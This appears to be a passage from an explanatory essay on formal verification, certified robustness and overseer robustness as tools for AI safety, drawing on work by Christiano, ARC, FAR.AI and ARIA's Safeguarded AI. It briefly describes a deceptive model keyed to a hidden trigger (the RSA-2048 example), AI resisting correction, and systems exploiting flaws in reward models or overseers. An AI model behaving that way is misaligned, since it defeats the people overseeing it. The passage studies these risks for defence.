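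Correct classification leaves little room for error, because the network has to follow a complicated boundary closely, but avoiding catastrophe might leave a lot. Even a network with random weights avoids malign failures, since it isn't competent enough to pursue anything. But a small change in a very capable system's choice of plan might be enough to cause great harm, and nobody has measured how much room for error such a system would have.

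### The problem of writing the specification

The main objection to this programme is that it assumes someone can say what counts as a catastrophe in terms a verifier can check. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a recent version of the worry behind this objection. Human preferences are too complex to codify, so AI systems pursue objectives that leave something out. The results so far have mostly been harmless and easy to fix, but the paper argues that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe.

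Christiano admits that specification looks at first like a fatal problem that nobody can fix, and offers some ways round it, none of which he finds satisfactory alone. One is to use an overseer as the specification, meaning a person, perhaps with AI assistance, who can look at an input and the system's response and recognise a malign failure. A verifier can't call on a person, so someone has to train a model of the overseer, which moves the problem to that model. But the overseer model never has to run in the deployed product, so it can be slow and careful, and the verifier can check a fast model against it. Christiano also suggests starting with weak models and narrow questions, where proofs are easier, and carrying the guarantees forward to stronger models.

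His most unusual idea is verification without an explicit specification. An adversary searches for an input on which the system behaves badly, and a verifier tries to prove that the search must fail. Checking every possible input would prove this, but there are far too many to check. The verifier shortens the proof by giving the adversary extra moves, including ones that could never happen.

Interval arithmetic already works like this. In the hand-worked certificate, for example, it lets the adversary give x2 two contradictory values at once. If even this overpowered adversary can't push the margin below zero, no real attacker can, so one short calculation replaces checking the endless list.

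This approach needs something that recognises a catastrophe when shown one, rather than a formula for "catastrophe", but the recogniser must be extended to judge the adversary's impossible moves too. That extension is the weak point. An overseer can judge whether a real response to a real request is terrible, but it isn't clear what it would mean to judge a request that contains two contradictory numbers in the same place. Christiano accepts that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and would no longer be a certificate in the usual sense.

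Hubinger develops a related idea, also from Christiano. A deceptive model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Nobody had factored it when Hubinger wrote, so no adversary could produce the triggering input, but someone might publish the factors after the model was in use. Hubinger therefore lets the adversary describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing it. The overseer then estimates how likely the situation is and how likely the model is to misbehave in it. This catches failures that no test on actual inputs could, but it gives only an estimate, which depends on the overseer being able to understand the model's internal workings.

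Most verification methods assume that checking the specification is fast and uses negligible resources, but consulting an overseer takes time and resources. A worst-case guarantee may need orders of magnitude more checks than it took to train the network, and the ratio grows in more complex environments. Christiano replies that a slow specification makes verification only somewhat more demanding, and that where the property is easy and the task is hard, verification might add little to the resources needed for training. This answers the claim that verification must be prohibitively demanding, but it again assumes that the property is easy.

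Christiano's later work keeps the worst-case aim and largely gives up on certificates. *My research methodology* asks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, tries to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* writes the quantity as

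P(C(M(x))), with x drawn from D.

Here D is a process that produces inputs, M(x) is the model's response, and C checks whether the response is catastrophic. The probability of a catastrophic response may matter even if it is tiny and no one has ever seen a failure.

ARC now hopes to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights and then train the network until the estimate is acceptably small. Its rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. So far it has a method for estimating the average output of simple networks on normally distributed inputs, which outperforms ordinary sampling when averaged over random weights. These calculations can rely on assumptions without rigorous justification, so they are weaker than proofs. They also still need C. One ARC researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a system to.

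### Overseers have to be robust too

If an overseer stands in for a written specification, a system that can fool the overseer can satisfy the specification without behaving well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, centres on this problem. Most plans for aligning an AI system use other AI systems to train or check it. One of these is often a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate a response. The main system learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad responses, training will push the main system towards them.

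The most direct link between robustness and goals is that a flaw in a reward model can shape what another network learns to pursue, whereas a flaw in a finished network's answers may be benign. FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high for training on a learned reward model and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, because the system is trained to match examples rather than to earn a high score. These ratings are subjective, but they rest on the sound reasoning that the danger depends on whether the main system can exploit flaws in the helper model used to train or supervise it, and whether it gains by doing so.

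Greater skill doesn't seem to remove the weakness. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The opponent was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The team had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because playing Go means withstanding an opponent.

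A certificate for a reward model could prove that the model gives the same verdict on every response close to a given one. But a system in training isn't confined to small changes. It can move to responses unlike anything that people have rated, just as KataGo's opponent won by playing unusual games rather than slightly altered normal ones. In 2023 FAR.AI knew of no effective defence against such unrestricted attacks outside toy settings. So the argument shows that robust overseers matter for alignment, but they would need a much broader kind of robustness than certificates provide.

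FAR.AI doubts that robustness will be solved in time. It counts the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, a low standard similar to Christiano's. It estimated a 20% chance of meeting that standard before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of meeting it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never meeting it. It is therefore more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when some of the helper systems can be fooled.

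### Moving the proof from answers to outcomes

Another weakness of a specification for a network's answers is that the harm usually comes from what the answers lead to. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proving claims about those consequences. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

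A guarantee of safe conduct has to relate a network's inputs to outcomes in the world, whereas a robustness certificate relates them only to the network's answers. If an AI system controls a power grid, a certificate could show that a small error in a sensor reading won't change the system's command. Proving that the command won't overload a line would require a model of the grid.

The AI system can remain a black box. In the simplest arrangement, it proposes an action, and the action goes ahead only if the verifier can prove it safe. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach does not require knowing the system's goal, because a system with a bad goal could only take actions that pass the check. This answers the two-network argument much better than any number of local certificates, because the verifier only has to prove that each proposed action is safe, not that the system would behave well on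 untried inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. A robustness certificate from a sound verifier would probably rank at level 9 of 10 on their scale for verifiers, where a bound on the chance of failure is certain to hold. But the property it proves would rank at only about level 3 of 7 on their scale for specifications, among hand-written rules for limited properties.

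People who hold this view accept that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require reading beliefs out of a network. A measurable proxy for harm may work well until a capable system optimises against it, and then stop tracking actual harm. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve the problem either, because even unlimited data of most kinds fits more than one set of preferences.

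The best reply in defense of this view is that a safety specification doesn't have to contain everything people want. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with objectives that a system pursues, where anything left out may be sacrificed. A safety specification is a limit that a system can satisfy completely, and going further gains nothing. It can also apply to a whole machine when nobody can specify the parts. For example, no one can define which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian, but it is much easier to state that a car must not hit pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates disagree.

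This makes the requirement much weaker but doesn't remove it. A system that pursues something the specification forbids will still search for actions that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. More capable systems therefore need more complete specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what a system should do. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers another approach, but it doesn't make the statement any easier to write.

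### Whether anyone can prove things about the physical world

Other critics focus on the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who likes formal methods and maintains the testing tool Hypothesis, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework replaces the original problem with the problem of showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He adds that even a language model with a few billion weights is far too large for today's verifiers.

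Engineering experience supports some of this caution. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered faults in the program, but not the descent through the atmosphere or a faulty transistor in the computer. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none of them offers a proof that its cars won't crash.

Machines that make DNA are the most disputed example. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a given sequence is harmless to people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, while a virus may take years to show its effects on a human body. But Dalrymple and colleagues describe two guarantees. The objection barely applies to the first, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens,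 which requires a list of sequences and a way of recognising them. It is very strong against the second, a system that verifies that the risk of any harmful use of a sequence stays below a set limit.

Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, answers that engineers can design new systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify existing ones. They can start with simple parts such as sensors and memory chips and build up. He also argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens under ordinary conditions on Earth. The 2024 paper makes a similar claim about physics but concedes that whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells as well as on physical law, and that someone has to measure that state.

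Designing a system so that it can be verified works well when the aim is to protect the system itself. A programmer can prove that a program will never run two motors against each other. It is much harder to prove that the program won't harm something else, for instance by sending innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown fault in a stranger's database. The proof would need to cover that database and everything else the program might reach. Most fears about an AI system with bad goals are about harm to things outside the system.

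Dalrymple and colleagues have a direct reply about errors in the world model, which is to count them. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at one in a thousand, the formula gives about 90% for a hundred steps and 37% for a thousand. They therefore suggest giving a system permission to act for a limited time, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup ready to take over. The result is only as accurate as the value of q, and nobody knows how to find that value for a model of human society.

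They also argue that any plan for safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs. This seems right, and it answers the objection that the framework achieves nothing. They argue less convincingly that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work. But the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that no human auditor can read.

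### The programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with the aim of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

That aim has since changed. ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that general AI models had improved so quickly that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judges that timely international agreement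 on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. It would be useful against any attacker, human or AI, whatever the attacker wanted. But verifying a firewall is a long way from proving that an advanced AI system behaves safely, because a system that means harm could still act through everything the firewall doesn't protect.

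The change of plan unexpectedly helps with the problem of overseers. Dalrymple notes that a small, trusted proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a program has to be correct in all cases, not just the tested ones. An AI system trained to satisfy a proof checker has little opportunity to use the tricks that work on a reward model. But the checker confirms only that the program meets its specification. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and check for themselves.

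## Whether a stable answer is a correct answer

A classifier that gives every input the same answer is certified everywhere, because no small change to an input can alter its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) treat this classifier as the extreme case of robustness in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Its answer stays the same even when a picture of one thing is turned into a picture of another. If certificates are a first step towards proving safe conduct, something else has to show that the stable answers are correct.

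Cullen and colleagues give an example for randomized smoothing in which the base classifier ignores its input and returns the same answer 75% of the time. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of about 0.34, whether or not the answer is right.

Certified accuracy counts a stable answer only if it is correct, but this is a weak safeguard when there are few classes. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, smoothed a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Once the noise reached σ = 0.2, certified accuracy settled at 45%. Most of that came from photographs without a smile, because the classifier had shifted towards answering "no smile" for every photograph.

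### Certified wrong answers

A certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of answer, but the original answer may already be wrong. Cullen and colleagues point out that if the network is right about an unaltered picture, the nearest change may be an adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the picture and the network is wrong, the nearest change may be another wrong answer or a return to the right one. A running system gets a distance in every case, with no way to determine which case applies. They conclude that the only reliable information is the absence of a certificate.

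Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that an attacker can produce certified wrong answers on purpose. They altered pictures by more than the certified radius but kept them looking natural to a person. The classifiers misclassified these pictures and issued certificates for the wrong answers. The table compares the average certified radius of these pictures with that of natural ones. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

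| Pictures | σ | Natural | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger radii than the natural pictures at every noise level, so a system that trusted only large radii would have favored the wrong answers. On ImageNet, the natural pictures had much larger radii at the two higher noise levels. But the ImageNet attack was more limited, because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes. The certificates for the wrong answers are still valid, because a certificate shows only that an answer is stable.

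When nobody is attacking the network, a certificate is fairly good evidence that an answer is right. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, tested small networks on ten kinds of traffic sign. Requiring a certificate with a small radius removed about 75% of the misclassified pictures but only 11% of the correctly classified ones. A right answer was therefore about 3.6 times as likely as a wrong one to receive the certificate (0.89 divided by 0.25), so having the certificate raises the odds that an answer is right by the same factor.

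A certificate's radius becomes weaker evidence of correctness as the pictures depart from the training conditions, which is where a user most needs to know whether to trust the network. One way to measure this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a larger radius than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% would make the radius useless as a guide. For the best network, this figure was 88% on ordinary test pictures, 77% on signs rotated by up to 30 degrees, and 54% on signs shrunk by varying amounts, down to a tenth of their size.

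### Right at the centre, wrong inside the ball

Certified accuracy compares the network's answer with a label only at the centre of each ball. Researchers usually assume that the changes within a ball are too small to alter the true label, meaning the answer competent people would give. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A black background pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white stroke can fall to 0.6, which makes it possible to fade part of one digit and sketch in another.

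The researchers altered digits in two ways, both within the radius. For 100 random test images, a program searched the training set for a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the test image as far towards that image as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, using an editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. They were unanimous on 98 of 100 unaltered ones.

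At least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The certified network's labels matched people's on 63% of the automated images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and 12% of the handmade ones, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. The network's outputs were consistent with its certificates, and it gave 96% of the automated images their original label. Most of the disagreement arose because the network kept the original label on images that people labeled differently.

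An invariance error occurs when a small change to an input alters its true label but the network keeps its old answer. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If a certificate's radius is larger than ε*(x), the ball around x contains inputs with different true labels. The certificate guarantees that the network gives them all the same answer, so the network must be wrong somewhere in the ball. Suppose, for example, that for the small hand-worked network the true label is A when x1 is at least 0.8 and B otherwise. The certificate at (1, 0) with radius 0.25 covers the point (0.75, 0), where the true label is B, and guarantees that the network answers A there.

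The researchers built those images to change people's minds, so the 12% figure doesn't describe a typical point in the ball. But a certificate covers every point, so the worst points are a fair test of whether it also guarantees correctness. The program's images changed people's answers less than half as often as the handmade ones did, which shows how much a weak search can miss.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues found the reverse error, in which a verifier counts a reasonable answer as a failure. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, they examined counterexamples that a leading verifier had found within 0.03 of test digits. They judged that people would accept the network's answer in about 13% of them (the counts in the paper give 11%), such as "6" for a loop that looks like both a 0 and a 6. On CIFAR-10 the share was about 6%. When they changed the property to allow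 any label that at least three of nine other classifiers gave the original digit, the figure for digits fell to 3.2%. The change is sensible, but it makes the proof depend on the labels from nine more networks. It also shows that some images have no single true label, even before they are perturbed.

### How a larger radius can favour the wrong feature

Tramèr and colleagues also found that more robust networks make more invariance errors. They tested networks on images that an automated method had changed by up to 0.3, altering people's answers. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained for changes of that size agreed on none. In a further series of networks, those trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less. Even networks that could withstand only changes below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

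Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that shows how a stable answer can be wrong. It first turns every pixel with brightness below 0.5 black and every pixel above 0.5 white. On a purely black and white digit, changing pixels by 0.4 has no effect, because 0.4 goes back to black and 0.6 back to white. This makes the classifier extremely robust, but if someone draws a faint 4 over a 1, the rest of the network still receives the original 1.

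Such a classifier can still score well on ordinary tests. The standard digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the test set contains nothing like a faint 4 drawn over a 1. Tramèr and colleagues explain the problem with a mathematical model, which I simplify to two features. The true label is the sign of x1, which is either +0.5 or −0.5. The other feature, x2, is either +1 or −1. In general, x2 is almost unrelated to the label, but in the tidied data used for training and testing it has the same sign as x1 in, say, 95% of cases.

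| Rule the network follows | Accuracy on the tidied data | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of x1 (the true feature) | Nearly 100% | Just under 0.5 |
| Sign of x2 (the substitute) | About 95% | Just under 1 |

A developer who requires a radius of 0.8 will reject the network that follows the true feature and accept the one that follows the substitute. At that radius an attacker can always flip the true label without changing the accepted network's answer.

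If the developer intended the network to follow x1, a certificate with radius 0.8 proves that it does not. At a radius of 0.4, both networks can be certified, and on 95% of the data both also give the correct answer throughout the ball. So even a certificate for a correct answer may not show which feature the network is tracking.

Real data probably contains substitutes of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8 in general, but that it works fairly well in the standard collection and remains predictive under changes of 0.4. They trained networks on rotated and shifted digits to make such shortcuts less useful. Those networks agreed with people more often, but the ones trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

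The experiments used digits because no one could yet train networks to withstand such large changes on photographs. Certified radii for photographs are much smaller, so invariance errors should be rarer. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moves the photograph a straight-line distance of 19, while Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet result was for a radius of 0.5. The gap is narrower when the limit applies to each pixel separately. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that changes of 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, and 8/255 is a common limit in robustness research.

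### Certificates on meaningless inputs

Some inputs have no true label at all, and a network can earn certificates there too. Take the hand-worked network again. At the point (a, 0), with a at least 1, interval bounds put the input to each ReLU at a − 2ε or more. The smallest margin is then 2(a − 2ε) − 1, which reaches zero at

ε = (2a − 1)/4.

The certificate is 0.25 at (1, 0) and 49.75 at (100, 0). If every real input has coordinates between 0 and 1, then (100, 0) does not correspond to any real input, but its certificate is 199 times as large as the one at (1, 0).

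Franco and colleagues proved that this happens in ReLU networks generally. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and the scores are linear functions of the input within each. Almost any input, multiplied by larger and larger numbers, eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the top answer's lead grows in proportion to the multiplier, while the effect of changing a coordinate by a fixed amount stays the same. The ball in which the answer holds therefore keeps growing, provided the region is wide enough to contain it. The proof also requires that no two classes' scores have the same slopes in that region, which is a weak condition.

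Franco and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph can be that far from the training data, because pixel values have a maximum. They therefore tested whether certificates could at least separate traffic signs from unrelated pictures, such as animals, vehicles and house numbers. For networks trained with adversarial examples or random noise, a traffic sign had a larger certified radius than an unrelated picture between 55% and 72% of the time. For a network trained to give low-confidence answers on unrelated pictures, this happened only 19% to 34% of the time, so the unrelated pictures usually had the larger radius. A simple check of that network's confidence separated the two kinds about 98% of the time. Franco and colleagues reasonably conclude that a system using certificates also needs a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

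### Regions that follow meaning

People who see certificates as a first step can reply that these objections apply only to certificates that cover a ball around an input. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity, and a region with a better shape could include the changes that don't matter and leave out the ones that do. Two 2026 papers try to build such regions.

Niazi and colleagues fit the shape of the certified region to the data. For each photograph, they find the 500 most similar training images, work out the directions in which those images vary, and add more noise in the directions where the variation is larger. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of r√λ in a direction with variance λ, where r is the radius from the ordinary smoothing formula. It is therefore longest in the directions where similar faces differ most.

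On the smile task at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92% with the shaped noise and 45% with ordinary noise. This comparison is misleading on its own, because at the same σ the ordinary noise is about six times as large overall. When Niazi and colleagues gave both kinds the same average size, the figures were 91% and 80%. With twice as much noise, they were 86% and 47%. Most of the advantage came from confining the noise to at most 500 of roughly 150,000 directions, since equal noise in those directions alone reached 82%. An attacker can use any of the directions left out, so the method suits natural variation rather than attack, and Niazi and colleagues present it that way.

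A deeper problem is that the data also vary in the feature the network is supposed to detect. The network's task is to decide whether a person is smiling. Niazi and colleagues report that their noise produces faces with altered smiles and open or closed mouths, and they count this as a success because the changes are meaningful. If a change within the ellipsoid removes a smile, the certificate guarantees an invariance error. Certified accuracy can't reveal this, because it uses only the label of the original photograph.

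Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use words to set the shape. Their method works on CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers and labels an image by finding the text most similar to it. They take two phrases, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", and gradually turn the image's list of numbers from the first phrase towards the second, leaving the rest of it unchanged. If φ is the angle of the turn, the margin between any two labels has the form

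A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

so they can calculate exactly where the answer changes. In their example, the model's answer remains "gyoza" for 77% of the way and then becomes "samosa".

To test whether this path matches real changes in appearance, they compared it with sequences of images. They measured how far the two differed in the share of the path on which the answer holds. For generated images of flowers changing shape, the average difference was 8.7 percentage points, compared with 19.3 for an older method that blends two images. For real photographs of cars in different colours, it was 11.3 points, compared with 32.8. The new method did less well on aircraft seen from different angles, at 26.8 points compared with 31.9.

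These certificates concern changes that a person can name, which is a real advance over limits on pixels. But the method assumes that CLIP's own similarity score measures how triangular something is, so it relies on the model under test to measure the change. If the score is a poor measure of "triangular", the certificate will cover the wrong changes. Yang and colleagues can allow for a mismatch, but they leave its size to the user and do not estimate it for real images. The certificate also shows where the model's answer changes, but not where it should change; a triangular gyoza, for example, is arguably still a gyoza.

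Tramèr and colleagues proved a lemma that limits what any approach of this kind can achieve. A distance is aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. The lemma states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, ten labelled images, one of each digit, are enough to classify every digit perfectly, because the example nearest to a new image always has the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others.

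So we can't expect a better distance to solve the whole problem. This is the specification problem again, except that we have to specify a region instead of a rule. But the lemma is about a distance that is right for all inputs, while a useful certificate needs only a region around one input that doesn't cross the true boundary. That region can leave out many inputs with the same label. An ordinary ball works if it is small enough. Better shapes could make the safe region larger, and the lemma gives no reason to doubt this.

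### What a small certificate establishes

Write T(x) for the true label of x. If the network is right at x, and every input x′ in the ball has the same true label as x, then

f(x′) = f(x) = T(x) = T(x′).

The network is right everywhere in the ball if it gives every input there the same answer it gives x, that answer is correct for x, and the correct answer is the same throughout the ball. The certificate proves the first condition, someone who labels x establishes the second, and the third is an assumption about how people see the inputs. For an unambiguous digit and a radius of 0.007, like the one Le and Cao used, the assumption is hard to doubt, because no pixel changes by even 1% of the full range. Together, the three conditions prove that no attack inside the ball can cause a wrong answer.

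People can check the third equality, though a verifier can't. Researchers could take the networks, radii and shaped regions now in use and ask skilled editors to change what people see without leaving the certified region. A separate group would then label the results without seeing the originals. Tramèr and colleagues have already shown that the outcome can depend heavily on the radius. Their handmade changes to digits succeeded 26% of the time at a radius of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. For photographs, the most useful test would be at the limit of 8/255, and for the shaped regions it would be whether people still see a smile at the edge of the ellipsoid. Certified accuracy would be a good measure of correctness inside those regions if determined editors almost always failed, but if they often succeeded, some of the certificates would prove that the network is wrong somewhere in the region.

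## Whether certified regions can cover the inputs that matter

Even a certificate that proves the network's answer is correct throughout a ball of inputs places no limits on what the network does outside that ball. An obvious remedy is to certify more balls until they cover the whole input space.

Certified balls cannot cover every input of a network that gives more than one answer. Balls that touch share an input and so must share an answer, so a complete cover would force the network to be constant, as would requiring stability around every input. Some uncertified space has to remain wherever the answer changes. Smaller balls make these gaps thinner, so the practical question is how many balls it takes to cover nearly all the inputs that matter.

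### Counting the balls

A picture in CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If each number can change by up to 8/255, the certified ball is a box 16/255 wide in every direction. It fills at most

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴

of the space. Certifying all 10,000 test pictures would raise this to about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰.

Each image in the standard handwritten-digit dataset has 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. A ball of radius ε = 0.4 is a box 0.8 wide in each pixel. Any two different images made only of pure black and pure white pixels differ by 1 in at least one pixel, so no ball can contain both. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ such images, so a cover needs at least that many balls, or about 10²³⁶. Tramèr and colleagues found that people saw different digits inside the same ball at this radius, so a correct cover would need smaller balls and more of them.

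The same reasoning gives an exact count for balls of radius 8/255. Each ball is 16/255 wide, so it takes 16 to span the range from 0 to 1 in one dimension and 16ⁿ to cover all inputs with n numbers.

| Numbers per input | ε | Largest share one ball can fill | Balls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 8/255 | 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ | 10³⁶⁹⁹ |
| 784 | 0.4 | 10⁻⁷⁶ | 10²³⁶ |
| 30 | 8/255 | 10⁻³⁶ | 10³⁶ |
| 10 | 8/255 | 10⁻¹² | 10¹² |
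| 5 | 8/255 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ |

The first two rows show that certified regions cannot cover every possible picture. But almost every possible picture is meaningless static, and few people care what a network does with it.

### The reply that real inputs occupy fewer dimensions

Photographs of real things vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. An object can move, turn, change colour or stand in different light, and each of these changes alters many pixels together. On this view, the inputs that matter lie on a thin surface inside the space of all pictures, and certified regions need to cover only that surface.

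Suppose the surface has 30 dimensions and extends a distance of 1 in each. Covering it takes about 10³⁶ balls. A machine that issued a million certificates a second would need about 4 × 10²² years, far longer than the age of the universe. With 10 dimensions, the same machine would finish in 13 days. So whether the reply succeeds could depend on the number of dimensions, which someone would have to measure for each kind of input.

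The figure of 10³⁶ also rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that the surface is flat, when a surface that folds back and forth through the space has more area to cover. The second is that inputs stay on the surface, when an attacker can push them off it. Balls of radius 8/255 cover everything within 4/255 of the surface if every point on the surface is within 4/255 of a ball's centre. In 30 dimensions that takes 32³⁰ balls, or about 10⁴⁵.

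Some researchers make the surface explicit by putting an image generator in front of the network. Ladner and colleagues describe two sets of problems of this kind in the 2026 verification competition. In one, the generator draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that describe the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, by proof or counterexample. The other set concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator in this set takes two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 problems.

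This is an advance because a verifier can work through a region with four or five dimensions, while verifying the corresponding region in pixel space would be infeasible. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce. If a real camera has a cracked lens, or a deer stands on the taxiway, the resulting image may be far from any of these.

Covering even a single dimension can take many regions. In another set of problems in the competition, a camera moves along a line in an indoor scene. A typical region extends only a hundredth of a millimetre either way, so covering one metre would take 50,000 regions. Certifying that many is feasible, but they would cover only one camera movement in one scene.

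The reply is also weakest when applied to goals. If a network has an unintended goal, the situations that expose it may be rare or new, such as the first time the network has access to a large sum of money. There is no particular reason to expect a surface fitted to ordinary inputs to include those situations.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Vibecheck's makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

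| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety checks for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
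| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of inputs matters more here than the size of the network. In the first two rows, the region is much larger than a small ball around an example. It is the whole square from −2 to 2 in both inputs for the lattice networks, and every state within set limits for the control systems. Branch and bound works well on these networks because, with only a handful of inputs, it can split the region into a manageable number of pieces. The specification can also allow the network's answer to vary across the region rather than requiring it to be constant. For networks like these, a proof can cover every input within the limits.

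The sentence classifiers show how a proof might cover different wordings of a sentence. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another concerns medical queries. The benchmark's makers rewrote each sentence in several ways, turned every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then tried to prove that the classifier gave every point in the box the right label. In 61% of the boxes, it found a point with the wrong label. Such a point may not correspond to any sentence, so these failures don't necessarily mean that the classifier mislabels real sentences. The box may also leave out many rewordings that nobody thought of.

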